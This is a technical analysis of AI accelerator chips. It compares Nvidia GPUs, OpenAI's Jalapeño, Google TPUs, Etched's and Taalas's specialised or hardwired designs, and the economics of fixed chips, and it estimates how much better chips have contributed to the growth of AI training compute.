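The Rubin system had one advantage, speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Shan and colleagues expect this to make tokens three to five times cheaper once Jalapeño uses it too. The gain may be smaller for busy systems. In OpenAI's tests on DeepSeek R1, giving the GB300 speculative decoding reduced Jalapeño's lead in response time from 3.6 to 2.2 times, but its lead in peak throughput per watt only from 1.7 to 1.5 times.

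Nvidia also turned to more specialised hardware. In December 2025 it agreed to license the technology of Groq, a start-up whose chips keep all weights in on-chip memory, and to hire Groq's founder and other staff. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) calls the deal an acquisition, though formally it was not one.

In March 2026 Nvidia announced a rack of 256 Groq chips that works alongside Rubin GPUs to speed up decode. The rack has 128 GB of on-chip memory, enough to hold a quarter of a trillion-parameter model's weights at 4 bits each. Nvidia's approach uses different chips for different parts of inference, while OpenAI's uses one chip for all of it. Nvidia's should do better when the workload is large and its mix is predictable, and OpenAI's when the mix changes often.

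### The leading chips compared

| Chip | 4-bit petaFLOP/s | 8-bit petaFLOP/s | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | Power (watts) | 4-bit operations per byte at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 15 | 5 | 288 | 8 | 1,400 | 1,900 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 | 17.5 | 288 | about 20 | 1,800–2,300 | 1,800 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 13.4 | 3.4 | 216 | 15.4 | 700 | 870 |
| Google TPU 8t | 12.6 | 6.3 | 216 | 6.5 | – | 1,900 |
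| Google TPU 8i | 10.1 | – | 288 | 8.6 | – | 1,200 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 10 | 5 | 216 | 7 | 750 | 1,400 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 144 | 4.9 | – | 500 |

All but two of these figures are manufacturers' ratings for dense matrices, not benchmark results. Rubin's bandwidth is estimated from the memory speed that Shan and colleagues report. The 8t's 8-bit speed is estimated as half its 4-bit speed, because Google says the 4-bit format doubles throughput.

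The last column gives the arithmetic intensity, in operations per byte, at which a chip stops being memory-bound. Jalapeño needs less than half as many operations per byte as either Nvidia GPU to reach its peak speed. With 4-bit weights, it gets there when about 220 users share each reading of the weights, compared with about 470 on a GB300. Trainium3 needs even fewer operations per byte, but mainly because its arithmetic is slow.

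### How AI compute divides between GPUs and custom chips

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives the totals shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

| Designer | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
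| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

GPUs from Nvidia and AMD supplied about 70% of new AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's chips about 27%. More recently, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia's share at about three-fifths in November 2026. The best current estimate is that GPUs supply about two-thirds and custom chips most of the rest.

TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, but TPUs' share of all AI computing power shipped may not have risen much. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, total shipments would have reached about 9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter. Broadcom's TPUs, at 2 million H100-equivalents, would then be about 22% of the total, almost the same as Google's share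 at the end of 2025.

Other estimates of Nvidia's share are higher. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, gives it about 90% of the accelerator market. Nvidia's share of sales revenue tends to be higher than its share of computing power because it charges more per unit of computing power, and because chips that Google makes for itself may not count as sales.

H100-equivalents have weaknesses too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and that peak speed is an imperfect guide to real performance. Because the measure compares speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, it would count Jalapeño as 1.7 H100s and a GB300 as 2.5, although their 4-bit speeds are nearly equal. The estimates also leave out Microsoft's and Meta's own chips, which are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's.

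### Reasons to build custom chips and reasons to buy GPUs

Nvidia's profit margin is a strong reason to build custom chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. At a gross margin of 75%, it would sell for $25,600. A supplier with a margin of 55%, roughly that of Nvidia's closest competitor according to 虎嗅网, would charge $14,200 for the same chip. If a custom chip cost $1 billion to design, the saving per chip would cover that after about 88,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom ships roughly 800,000 TPUs a quarter, but few other companies need chips on that scale.

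At these prices, a custom chip could be only slightly more than half as fast as a GPU that costs the same to make, and still match its cost per operation. A company can therefore profit from its own chip without any gain from specialisation, so the growth of custom chips is weak evidence that there are still such gains to be made.

Cloud companies also design their own chips because they are building data centres faster than they can obtain chips. Custom chips do little to ease this shortage because most of them come from the same TSMC factories as Nvidia's and need the same kinds of memory, and Nvidia has reserved much of the advanced capacity.

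A better fit between chip and workload matters most when electricity is scarce. A company that can't get more power for a data centre can earn more only by producing more tokens per watt. For inference, Jalapeño's results support this argument, but OpenAI planned to install only a limited number of systems in 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most production to take place towards the end of 2027.

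For most buyers, software is still the main reason to choose GPUs. Nearly every new model runs on Nvidia's chips from the start, while OpenAI has to write new low-level programs for each family of models, some of them about 3,000 lines long. AI is making these programs easier to write, and it helped OpenAI get three models from outside its original plan running well on Jalapeño within two months. Shan and colleagues think this could end Nvidia's software advantage, but note that Microsoft and Meta have worked on their chips for much longer with little success.

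GPUs are also easier to reuse, rent out or resell when a company's plans change. Air Street Press counted 15,327 mentions of the A100, a GPU from 2020, in its latest yearly survey of AI papers, compared with 264 for Groq, the most-cited start-up chip. OpenAI intends Jalapeño for its own use, at least for now (Roach, 2026, *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*). If the chip stopped suiting OpenAI's models, few other companies would have the software to run it.

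In an interview covered by 凤凰网's *老黄罕见认错！Anthropic市值暴涨10%，万亿巨兽算力却只给英伟达10%* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attributed all the growth of TPUs and Trainium to Anthropic, in which Google and Amazon had invested billions of dollars when Nvidia could not. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that about $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments involve TPUs.

But Huang's explanation leaves out Google itself, which by Epoch AI's estimate held TPUs equivalent to almost 4 million H100s at the end of 2025. In October 2026 OpenAI also said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first other major cloud company to offer them. Google still rents out Nvidia's GPUs, including Rubin, because its customers have different needs.

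## Chips for one architecture or one model

Two start-ups set out to build chips more specialised than any GPU, TPU or other custom chip used by the largest AI companies. Etched planned a chip that would run only Transformers. Taalas builds the weights of a single model into a chip's wiring, so the chip can run only that model. By the summer of 2026, Etched had dropped its Transformer-only design and AMD had agreed to buy Taalas.

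### Etched's bet on the Transformer

When Etched announced its Sohu chip in June 2024, it said it had built the Transformer architecture into the hardware. Sohu would not run convolutional or recurrent networks, the recommendation models behind Instagram's advertisements, or the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2. Etched wrote that "our chips will be useless" if another architecture replaces the Transformer. It claimed that this specialisation would let a server with eight Sohus process over 500,000 tokens per second with Llama 70B and replace 160 H100s. Etched had no working chip yet, so these numbers were projections.

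Etched's main argument for Sohu was that a chip without the circuitry for other programs would have room for many more multiply-add circuits than a GPU. It estimated that a 16-bit multiply-add circuit takes 10,000 transistors, and calculated that all such circuits in an H100's tensor cores use 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or about 3%. Etched also expected Sohu to reach over 90% of its peak speed, compared with about 30% for a GPU.

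Llama 70B needs about 140 billion operations per token, so 500,000 tokens per second requires 8.75 petaFLOP/s per chip, 4.4 times an H100's 8-bit peak. This is plausible only if Etched counted prompt tokens, which made up 94% of the tokens in its benchmark. Its claim was therefore mostly about prefill, the processing of prompts.

Power was an obstacle as well as area. An H100 uses about 0.35 picojoules per 8-bit operation at its peak, and at that rate 8.75 petaFLOP/s would take about 3,100 watts. The H100 and Etched's chip both use TSMC's 4-nanometre technology, so better transistors would not have made up the difference. Removing a GPU's instruction overhead saves only about a fifth of the energy of its matrix instructions. To use so many multipliers, Etched had to make each operation use much less energy.

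### What Etched delivered in 2026

The trading firm Jane Street received Etched's first rack in July 2026. According to the company press release *Etched Raises $300M at a $10.3 Billion Valuation to Scale Production* (StorageNewsletter, 2026), the hardware is "architecture-agnostic". It runs large mixture-of-experts models from DeepSeek and Qwen, as well as Mamba, a recurrent design known as a state-space model. Etched had previously said that state-space models were among the designs that would make its chips useless.

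Etched did not explain the change in its 2026 announcements. The closest it came was the selling point that customers no longer need to bet their infrastructure on one model design. Hamid (2026), in *Etched*, writes that the founders' thesis "expanded to inference more broadly" as the market evolved, but he is one of the company's investors. Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*, calls the change a pivot.

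The new design relies on two techniques, neither of which depends on the Transformer. The first is low-voltage inference. Etched says in *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) that its arithmetic circuits run at under half the voltage of most AI chips. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter. However, transistors switch more slowly at low voltage. If the clock speed also halves, each multiplier draws an eighth of the power, so the same power supply can run eight times as many multipliers, which together do four times as much work.

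This uses more chip area to save energy, which makes sense if multipliers really take up only 3% of a GPU's transistors. A fourfold saving would cut the power used for arithmetic from the 3,100 watts above to about 800. But halving the voltage doubles the current needed for the same power, and a higher current is harder to deliver evenly across a chip. Etched says it had to design its own voltage regulators, power networks and cooling plates. It claims to run trillion-parameter models at over 80% of peak speed without overheating, whereas other chips often sustain less than half.

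The second technique, cluster-scale memory, is meant for decode. HBM is large but slow, while SRAM, the fast memory on the chip, has little room for weights. Etched uses both, and connects the SRAM of all the chips in a system into one shared pool. The links between chips have to be fast because a chip may need data from another chip's SRAM at every layer. Deutscher cites a Wall Street Journal report that Etched's links complete some communication tasks almost six times as fast as rival links. Etched has not given the size or bandwidth of the pool.

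Etched also reported record speed and efficiency in early customer tests but gave no figures. It has over $1 billion in customer contracts, which suggests that buyers who tested the hardware liked it, although one customer, Jane Street, is also an investor. None of this shows how efficient a Transformer-only chip would have been, because Etched moved away from that design before selling one.

### How Taalas builds a model into a chip

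Taalas went further and built its design. In February 2026 it introduced the HC1, a chip that contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Taalas says the chip has 53 billion transistors and an area of 815 square millimetres, about as large as a single chip can be. TSMC makes it with a 6-nanometre process, which is older than the one used for Nvidia's H100.

The weights are in mask ROM, a type of read-only memory that game cartridges once used. A factory builds a chip in layers, first the transistors and then the metal wiring above them, and shapes each layer with stencils called photomasks. In mask ROM, each transistor either connects to the wire that reads it or does not, and the pattern of connections stores the data. To change the data, the factory needs a different mask for the wiring.

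The simplest version uses ternary weights (−1, 0 or 1). *Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026) describes a circuit in which each transistor connects to a positive wire, a negative wire or neither, and these connections replace both the memory and the multipliers. Suppose a neuron has inputs of 5, 3 and 7 and weights of 1, −1 and 0. The first transistor connects to the positive wire, the second to the negative wire and the third to neither, so the circuit computes 5 − 3 = 2.

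Taalas uses weights with more bits and keeps the details secret. Its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, said in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) that a single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and also does the multiplication. Pai interprets the company's patent filing as describing a more conventional design, in which a circuit reads the stored bits and ordinary logic next to it multiplies. The filing doesn't cover the multiplication, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

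Either way, the saving in transistors is large. *TOM* (2026), which proposes a ternary chip for small devices, notes that ROM needs one transistor per bit, compared with six for SRAM. In SRAM, 8 billion 4-bit weights would take 192 billion transistors, more than three times as many as the HC1 has in total.

Because every weight sits next to the circuit that uses it, the chip has no weights to fetch from outside memory. Even if an H100 stored all 8 billion weights in 3 bits each, it could read them only about 1,100 times per second, which limits a single user to 1,100 tokens per second. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* lists the speeds that various systems reach with Llama 3.1 8B:

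| System | Tokens per second for one user | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 230 | Nvidia |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis |
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | Taalas |

When heise online tried the company's public chatbot, it answered at almost 16,000 tokens per second, so the speed is real.

### What the HC1 gives up

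The key-value cache changes with every token, so it can't go into ROM. The HC1 keeps it in SRAM, which limits the length of the text. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) found that the public service holds at most 6,144 tokens. With 16-bit numbers, the cache for that many tokens takes up about 0.8 GB. The 128,000 tokens that Llama 3.1 can handle would need almost 17 GB, far more SRAM than fits on a chip.

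The HC1 also stores the model's weights at reduced precision. Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip combines 3-bit and 6-bit weights, with some loss of quality. To estimate the loss, Manohararajah and Thangarasa had the service continue the openings of public documents and compared its word choices with those of 35 compressed versions of the same model. They concluded that the HC1 predicts text about 15% worse than the 16-bit original, or about as well as a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their method is indirect and they are developing a rival chip, but if they are right, the HC1's speed should be compared with that of a GPU running a model a fifth of the size. Taalas says its second-generation chip, the HC2, will use standard 4-bit numbers.

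Model size is a harder limit. The HC1 holds 8 billion parameters, and Taalas expects 20 billion per chip in the next generation, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 50 of those chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, most experts are idle for any given token, yet each needs its own circuitry.

Building the chip for a new model requires changing only two of its metal layers, and Taalas says it can go from finished weights to working hardware in two months. Owners can also adjust the model with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights held in SRAM. Still, the HC1's model, Llama 3.1 8B, was about a year and a half old when the chip came out.

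AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had reached a definitive agreement to acquire Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, but gave no price. AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs, so it seems to regard hardwired models as an addition to programmable chips.

### Research designs

Engineers have considered hardwiring neural networks since the 1980s, according to *Physical Foundation Models* (2026). Language models revived the idea because one model can now do many jobs. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes "neural cartridges", each holding one model, for laptops and phones. In *ROMA* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues put the base model in ROM and the adapters and key-value cache in SRAM. They calculate that a chip could hold an 8-billion-parameter model at 2 bits per weight and generate over 20,000 tokens per second. *BitROM* (2025) fits two ternary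 weights into each transistor, but Pai points out that it exists only as a layout. Pai contributes free software that turns a ternary model into photomask patterns, and he expects the first small test chip in 2027.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, designed a system for a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B. They estimate that a straightforward version would need more than 200 different sets of photomasks, costing $6 billion, so they put the weights in the wiring alone. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, so the wiring groups inputs that have the same weight, and the chip adds up each group and multiplies the sum once. For inputs of 5, 2, 7 and 1 with weights of 3, 0.5, 3 and 0.5, it computes 3 × (5 + 7) + 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 37.5, using two multiplications instead of four, and a neuron with 2,880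 inputs needs only 16 multiplications.

All 16 chips in the system then have identical transistors, and only the masks for a few upper metal layers differ. This cuts the cost of the masks from $480 million to $65 million. Liu and colleagues estimate that the first system would cost $184 million in total and that changing the weights later would cost $44.3 million.

They report that their design would be 5,555 times as fast as an H100, but the comparison is badly skewed. Their H100 produced only 45 tokens per second. GPT-oss 120B uses about 5 billion parameters per token. At 4 bits per parameter, an H100 could read that many about 1,300 times per second, and batching would raise total throughput further. The hardwired system's 249,960 tokens per second is a simulated total for up to 216 users.

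Liu and colleagues' cost estimates also depend on the H100 baseline. They calculate that over three years their system would do 12.7 times as much work per dollar as a cluster of H100s if the model never changed, and 8.6 times as much with new weights every year. If each H100 produced 450 tokens per second instead of 45, these ratios would fall to 1.3 and 0.9. However, they assume that only one rack is built, and further racks would be much cheaper because they could use the same masks.

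The circuits that hold the weights take up 69% of each chip's area but draw only an estimated 25% of its power. Most of the remaining power goes to the key-value cache, external memory, links between chips and attention, which use no less power when the weights are hardwired.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa propose a compromise that fixes the architecture but lets the owner load new weights. They measured the energy of one multiplication and addition in a simulated circuit and calculated that a token from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, needs at least 0.89 millijoules for arithmetic. An Nvidia B300 used 347 to 994 millijoules per token, depending on the number of users. A chip built for exactly this model, with all data in on-chip memory, would use 3.0 millijoules. When they redesigned the model and chip together without changing the model's quality, the figure fell to 0.52.

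That is 690 times less than a B300 uses with the same 12 users, but nobody has made the chip yet, and the B300 ran standard software. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that hand-tuned software would halve the gap. The comparison also favours small chips, because a 1.7-billion-parameter model uses only a tiny part of a B300's memory. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to attribute only to the choice of baseline.

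### When a fixed chip pays

Suppose a fixed chip and a programmable chip cost the same, and the fixed chip does A times as much work per year. The fixed chip does more work over its lifetime if

A × (life of the fixed chip) > (life of the programmable chip).

If a GPU is useful for five years and a hardwired model for one, A has to be more than 5. Design and mask costs raise the threshold. If they come to D dollars per model, spread over N chips that each cost c dollars to buy, the condition becomes

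A × (life of the fixed chip) > (life of the programmable chip) × (1 + D / Nc).

The table shows the advantage a fixed chip needs over a GPU that lasts five years. It assumes that either chip costs $10,000 and that design and masks for each new model cost $50 million, slightly more than Liu and colleagues' estimate for a change of weights.

| Model replaced after | No design cost | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
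|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 | 10.5 | 15 | 60 |
| 1 year | 5 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 30 |
| 2 years | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 15 |
| 3 years | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 10 |

Manufacturing time shortens the fixed chip's useful life. If the chip takes two months to make and its model is replaced after a year, it can be used for only ten months, and the threshold without design costs rises from 5 to 6. If the model is replaced after six months, the threshold rises from 10 to 15.

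Falling computing prices reduce the advantage a fixed chip needs over a GPU. If computing gets 30% cheaper each year, which is roughly a doubling of price-performance every two years, a GPU's work in its fifth year is worth only a quarter as much as in its first. Its work over all five years is then worth 2.8 times its first year's work, so a chip that lasts one year needs an advantage of only 2.8 times. Lower electricity bills would reduce the required advantage further.

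Taalas's vice president Paresh Kharya told The Next Platform that a custom version of the chip costs a hundredth as much as training the model. Sources disagree about how long models last. The Next Platform argues that the time between major releases is growing and that users get attached to older models. Manohararajah and Thangarasa write that small models change every few months, though the jobs they do stay the same. Nvidia released successive versions of its Nemotron models within 2026, which fits the shorter estimate better. An old model can stay useful for a narrow job such as sorting messages, but for general use an owner should probably count on a year or two at most.

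The A in the formula also has to measure total work, where the HC1's advantage is much smaller than it is in speed for one user. An H100 serving 295 users, each with about 1,500 tokens of text, reads 8 GB of weights and 58 GB of cache for every step, which takes 20 milliseconds. It can therefore generate up to 15,000 tokens per second in total. If an HC1 serves one user at a time, its total is 17,000 tokens per second.

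The HC1 has to be cheaper than GPUs to attract an operator who only wants cheap tokens. Bajic says it costs 20 times less to build, but heise online reported that Taalas had not announced a price. If the HC1 sold for $500 and a GPU for $10,000, and each model cost $50 million to set up, a run of 100,000 chips would pay off after the model had been in use for six months. A run of 10,000 would take almost three years. Taalas's real costs per model are probably lower, since it spent only $30 million to develop its entire first product. Customers who need very fast answers have a stronger reason to buy, because no number of GPUs will give a single user 17,000 tokens per second.

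### How stable the Transformer has been

A chip for one architecture can remain useful through many models, as long as they keep that architecture. Etched argued in 2024 that the best models had barely changed since GPT-2 in 2019 except in scale. This was true in outline, as Llama 3 still alternates attention with feed-forward networks, like GPT-2. Most changes up to then, such as sharing keys and values between attention heads, altered the sizes of the matrices more than the kinds of operation.

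Some newer models change the Transformer more deeply by combining attention with recurrent layers. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models use Mamba layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses a recurrent design in three of every four layers. A recurrent layer keeps a state of fixed size instead of a growing key-value cache, so it saves more memory as the input gets longer. Pure state-space models are still rare among leading language models, and hybrids keep some attention layers because a fixed-size state loses details of the text. The Transformer is therefore being modified rather than replaced, but a chip that can run only attention and feed-forward layers cannot run a hybrid.

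| Change in the model | GPU or TPU | Transformer-only chip | Manohararajah and Thangarasa's design | Hardwired model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Load them | Load them | Load them | New metal layers |
| Different number of layers or heads | Change settings | Change settings | New chip | New metal layers, if the model fits |
| Mamba in place of some attention | New program | New chip | New chip | Probably a new chip |

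This kind of risk alone does not necessarily rule out a Transformer-only chip. If the chip has a 20% chance each year of becoming useless, its expected life within a five-year period is 3.4 years, and it needs only a 1.5-fold advantage to compensate. At 50% a year, it needs a 2.6-fold advantage. Etched had claimed a tenfold advantage over Nvidia's Blackwell, which would have been far more than enough in either case.

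Etched dropped the design anyway, which suggests that fixing the architecture brought much less than a tenfold gain. The arithmetic of a Transformer supports this. In the GPT-3 layer described earlier, multiplications by weight matrices made up 88% of the operations, and any chip with good matrix units can do those. Only the remaining 12% or so, mostly attention, is specific to the Transformer, so keeping that part programmable sacrifices little performance. Customers may also have objected that a Transformer-only chip is of no use to a company that already uses hybrids.

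Small draft models are a safer use for fixed chips. In speculative decoding, a weak or outdated draft model slows the system but does not make its answers worse, because the large model still checks every token. In simulations by Manohararajah and Thangarasa, their chip drafted tokens for large models running on GPUs and made decoding for a single user up to 6.6 times as fast. The GPUs could switch to a new large model at any time, and the small chip would need only new weights to match it.

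## How much chip design adds to the growth of AI compute

The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and chips have improved much more slowly. At this rate, a chip ten times as efficient as today's would provide about 17 months of growth. Most of the increase has come from using more chips, so chip design has contributed less than the peak speeds in the previous sections suggest.

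### What determines training compute

The computation in a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × duration

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take 146 days on 100,000 H100s, each with a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved in practice).

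Chip utilisation and the length of training runs have little room to grow. Epoch AI puts utilisation in training at 20 to 70%. Going from 35% to 70% would double the computation, equal to about five months of growth. Longer runs supplied about a third of past growth, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by IAPS. If they kept supplying a third of a fivefold annual increase, runs would become 1.7 times as long every year. A three-month run would grow to two years within four years, and newer chips and methods would have overtaken it by the time it finished.

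That leaves the chips. A developer with $20 billion can buy 500,000 chips at $40,000 each. If every chip needs 2,000 watts, including its share of the cooling, running them all takes a gigawatt. A developer who can get only half a gigawatt can run only 250,000. In that case a chip that does twice the work per watt would double the developer's computing power, while a chip at half the price would add nothing. So the total speed depends on which resource runs out first:

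- if money is the limit, total FLOP/s = budget × FLOP/s per dollar
- if power is the limit, total FLOP/s = available power × FLOP/s per watt

Neither formula depends on the speed of a single chip. Nvidia can double that speed by putting two dies in one package, but this does not help a buyer if the package also costs twice as much and draws twice the power.

The budget has to cover more than chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, and that servers make up 60% of its total cost of ownership. Halving server prices would cut the total by 30%. A chip that did twice the work for the same price and power would save more, because the operator would also need only half as many buildings and cooling systems for the same work.

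Memory sets a low minimum on the number of chips. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their master copy, the gradients and running averages. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 16 trillion bytes, which fit on 56 chips with 288 GB each, not counting activations. Memory matters more for its effect on utilisation. With less memory per chip, the developer has to divide the model more finely, so the chips spend more time exchanging results.

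Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years, while 32-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. At those rates, memory capacity and bandwidth grow 5.7-fold in ten years and arithmetic speed grows 20-fold. PCI Express, the standard link between a CPU and an accelerator, became only four times as fast between 2011 and 2023. Nvidia's own links between H100s are seven times as fast as PCI Express, which is one reason large clusters use data-centre GPUs instead of gaming cards.

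### How fast chips have improved

Epoch AI has measured the relevant trends several times, with different chips and periods. The table converts its doubling times into yearly rates.

| Measure | Growth per year | 90% interval | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5-fold | 4- to 6-fold | Since 2020 |
| 16-bit speed per chip | 36% | – | AI accelerators |
| 32-bit speed per chip | 35% | 31–39% | 45 chips, 2010–2023 |
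| Performance per dollar, adjusted for number format | 49% | 36–66% | 24 chips, 2023–2025 |
| 32-bit performance per dollar | 39% | 27–54% | 33 chips, 2010–2023 |
| 32-bit performance per watt | 26% | 23–29% | 43 chips, 2010–2023 |
| Memory bandwidth | 19% | 15–26% | 47 chips, 2010–2023 |

The newest figure, 49%, is higher than the 30% Epoch AI gave when it introduced its hardware database. Epoch AI calculated the 49% by dividing the total performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years of data with one such jump are a weak basis for a trend. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, still gives a doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year, and places Blackwell on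 that trend. About 30% is probably the better long-run estimate.

The rate at which energy efficiency improves is less certain. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, reported a doubling every two years. Epoch AI's November overview also gives 40% a year, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies only 29%. Its example is a B200 that does three times as much computation per watt as an A100 from four years earlier, which works out to 32% a year.

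Estimates of growth in speed per chip also conflict. Epoch AI found growth of 36% a year in 16-bit arithmetic, but the introduction to its hardware database gives about 20% for "the raw number of operations per second" without explaining the method. Both pages treat the gains from matrix units and new number formats as additional to these figures, so those gains cannot explain the difference.

The choice of years can explain much of it. The 32-bit speed of ordinary cores in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose 34% a year from the K20X in 2012 to the H100 in 2022. It rose only 22% a year from the V100 in 2017 to Blackwell Ultra in 2025, because Nvidia gave priority to the matrix units, whose 16-bit speed rose 44% a year over the same period. The 36% also doesn't measure ordinary cores alone, because Epoch AI's data list the same 2.2 petaFLOP/s for the B200 under both ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and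 matrix units.

Changes of number format come on top of any rate measured in a fixed format. The same pair of chips can show very different progress, depending on what one counts:

| K20X (2012) to H100 (2022) | Gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 17 times | 34% |
| From 32-bit on ordinary cores to 16-bit on matrix units | 250 times | 75% |
| From 32-bit on ordinary cores to 8-bit on matrix units | 510 times | 88% |

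The 49% figure for performance per dollar mostly excludes gains from changing number formats. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits, so a chip that runs 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones scores the same in both formats. Only a speed-up of more than double raises the score, such as the tripling on Blackwell Ultra.

### Better chips or more chips

Growth rates multiply, so to divide the credit one has to compare their logarithms, which add. If chips get 1.36 times as fast each year and training compute grows 5-fold, everything else has to grow 3.7-fold, since 1.36 × 3.7 ≈ 5. The share that comes from faster chips is

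log 1.36 / log 5 = 0.13 / 0.70 = 19%.

The table repeats the calculation for other measures. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, which implies a 1.33-fold annual gain in computing power per watt. Epoch AI also reports that each year the leading AI supercomputers became 2.5 times as fast while their cost and power use doubled.

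| What grew | Growth per year | Better chips per year | Share from better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5-fold | 1.36-fold per chip | 19% |
| Largest training runs | 5-fold | 1.49-fold per dollar | 25% |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4-fold | 1.33-fold per watt | 21% |
| Leading supercomputers | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold per chip | 51% |
| Leading supercomputers | 2.5-fold | 1.25-fold per dollar or watt | 24% |
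| All AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 1.49-fold per dollar | 44% |

Better chips appear to account for half of the growth in supercomputer performance when measured per chip, but only a quarter when measured per dollar. The per-chip share is higher because it includes performance that owners gained by buying more expensive chips. For training runs, the estimates lie between a fifth and a quarter, close to the 27% that IAPS cites. Using the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals for training compute and performance per dollar widens the range to 17–37%. Spending accounts for most of the rest. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold annual growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2, almost exactly the measured growth in compute.

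Better chips account for a much larger share of growth in the last row than in the second, although chips improve at the same rate in both. Worldwide sales of computing power grow more slowly than the largest training runs, so the same improvement makes up more of the total growth.

"Better chips" includes better manufacturing and more silicon as well as better design. Suppose a developer moved from 16-bit arithmetic on A100s in 2020 to 8-bit arithmetic on GB300s in 2025. Peak speed per chip would have risen 16-fold, from 312 trillion to 5,000 trillion FLOP/s. Transistors per chip rose from 54 billion to 208 billion, a factor of 3.8, and the shorter number format contributed a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 2.1 covers everything else, including higher clock speeds. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would have increased about 4,700-fold over the same period.

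| Source | Factor | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More transistors per chip | 3.8 | 16% |
| From 16 to 8 bits | 2 | 8% |
| Other design changes and higher clock speed | 2.1 | 9% |
| More chips, longer runs and utilisation | 290 | 67% |

Specialisation therefore accounted for at most about 17% of the growth. The true figure is probably lower, because part of the gain in clock speed came from better transistors.

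### Dally's thousandfold gain

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gives design a much larger role. In his 2023 talk on deep-learning hardware, he calculated that the inference speed of a single Nvidia GPU had risen a thousandfold in ten years and divided the gain into four factors.

| Source | Factor | Share of the gain | Can it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 40% | Partly; Blackwell went from 8 to 4 bits, and only two halvings remain |
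| Complex instructions, such as matrix multiplication | 12.5 | 37% | Hardly; control now takes only about a fifth of the energy of a matrix instruction |
| Manufacturing, from 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5 | 13% | Yes, but more slowly |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | Only if developers can remove more weights without making the model worse |

The factors multiply to 1,000 (16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2), which also matches the chips' ratings. The K20X did 3.9 trillion 32-bit operations per second and the H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 500 times as many. Sparsity doubles this, because the H100 can skip half of the multiplications if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Models without this pattern get only the 500-fold gain.

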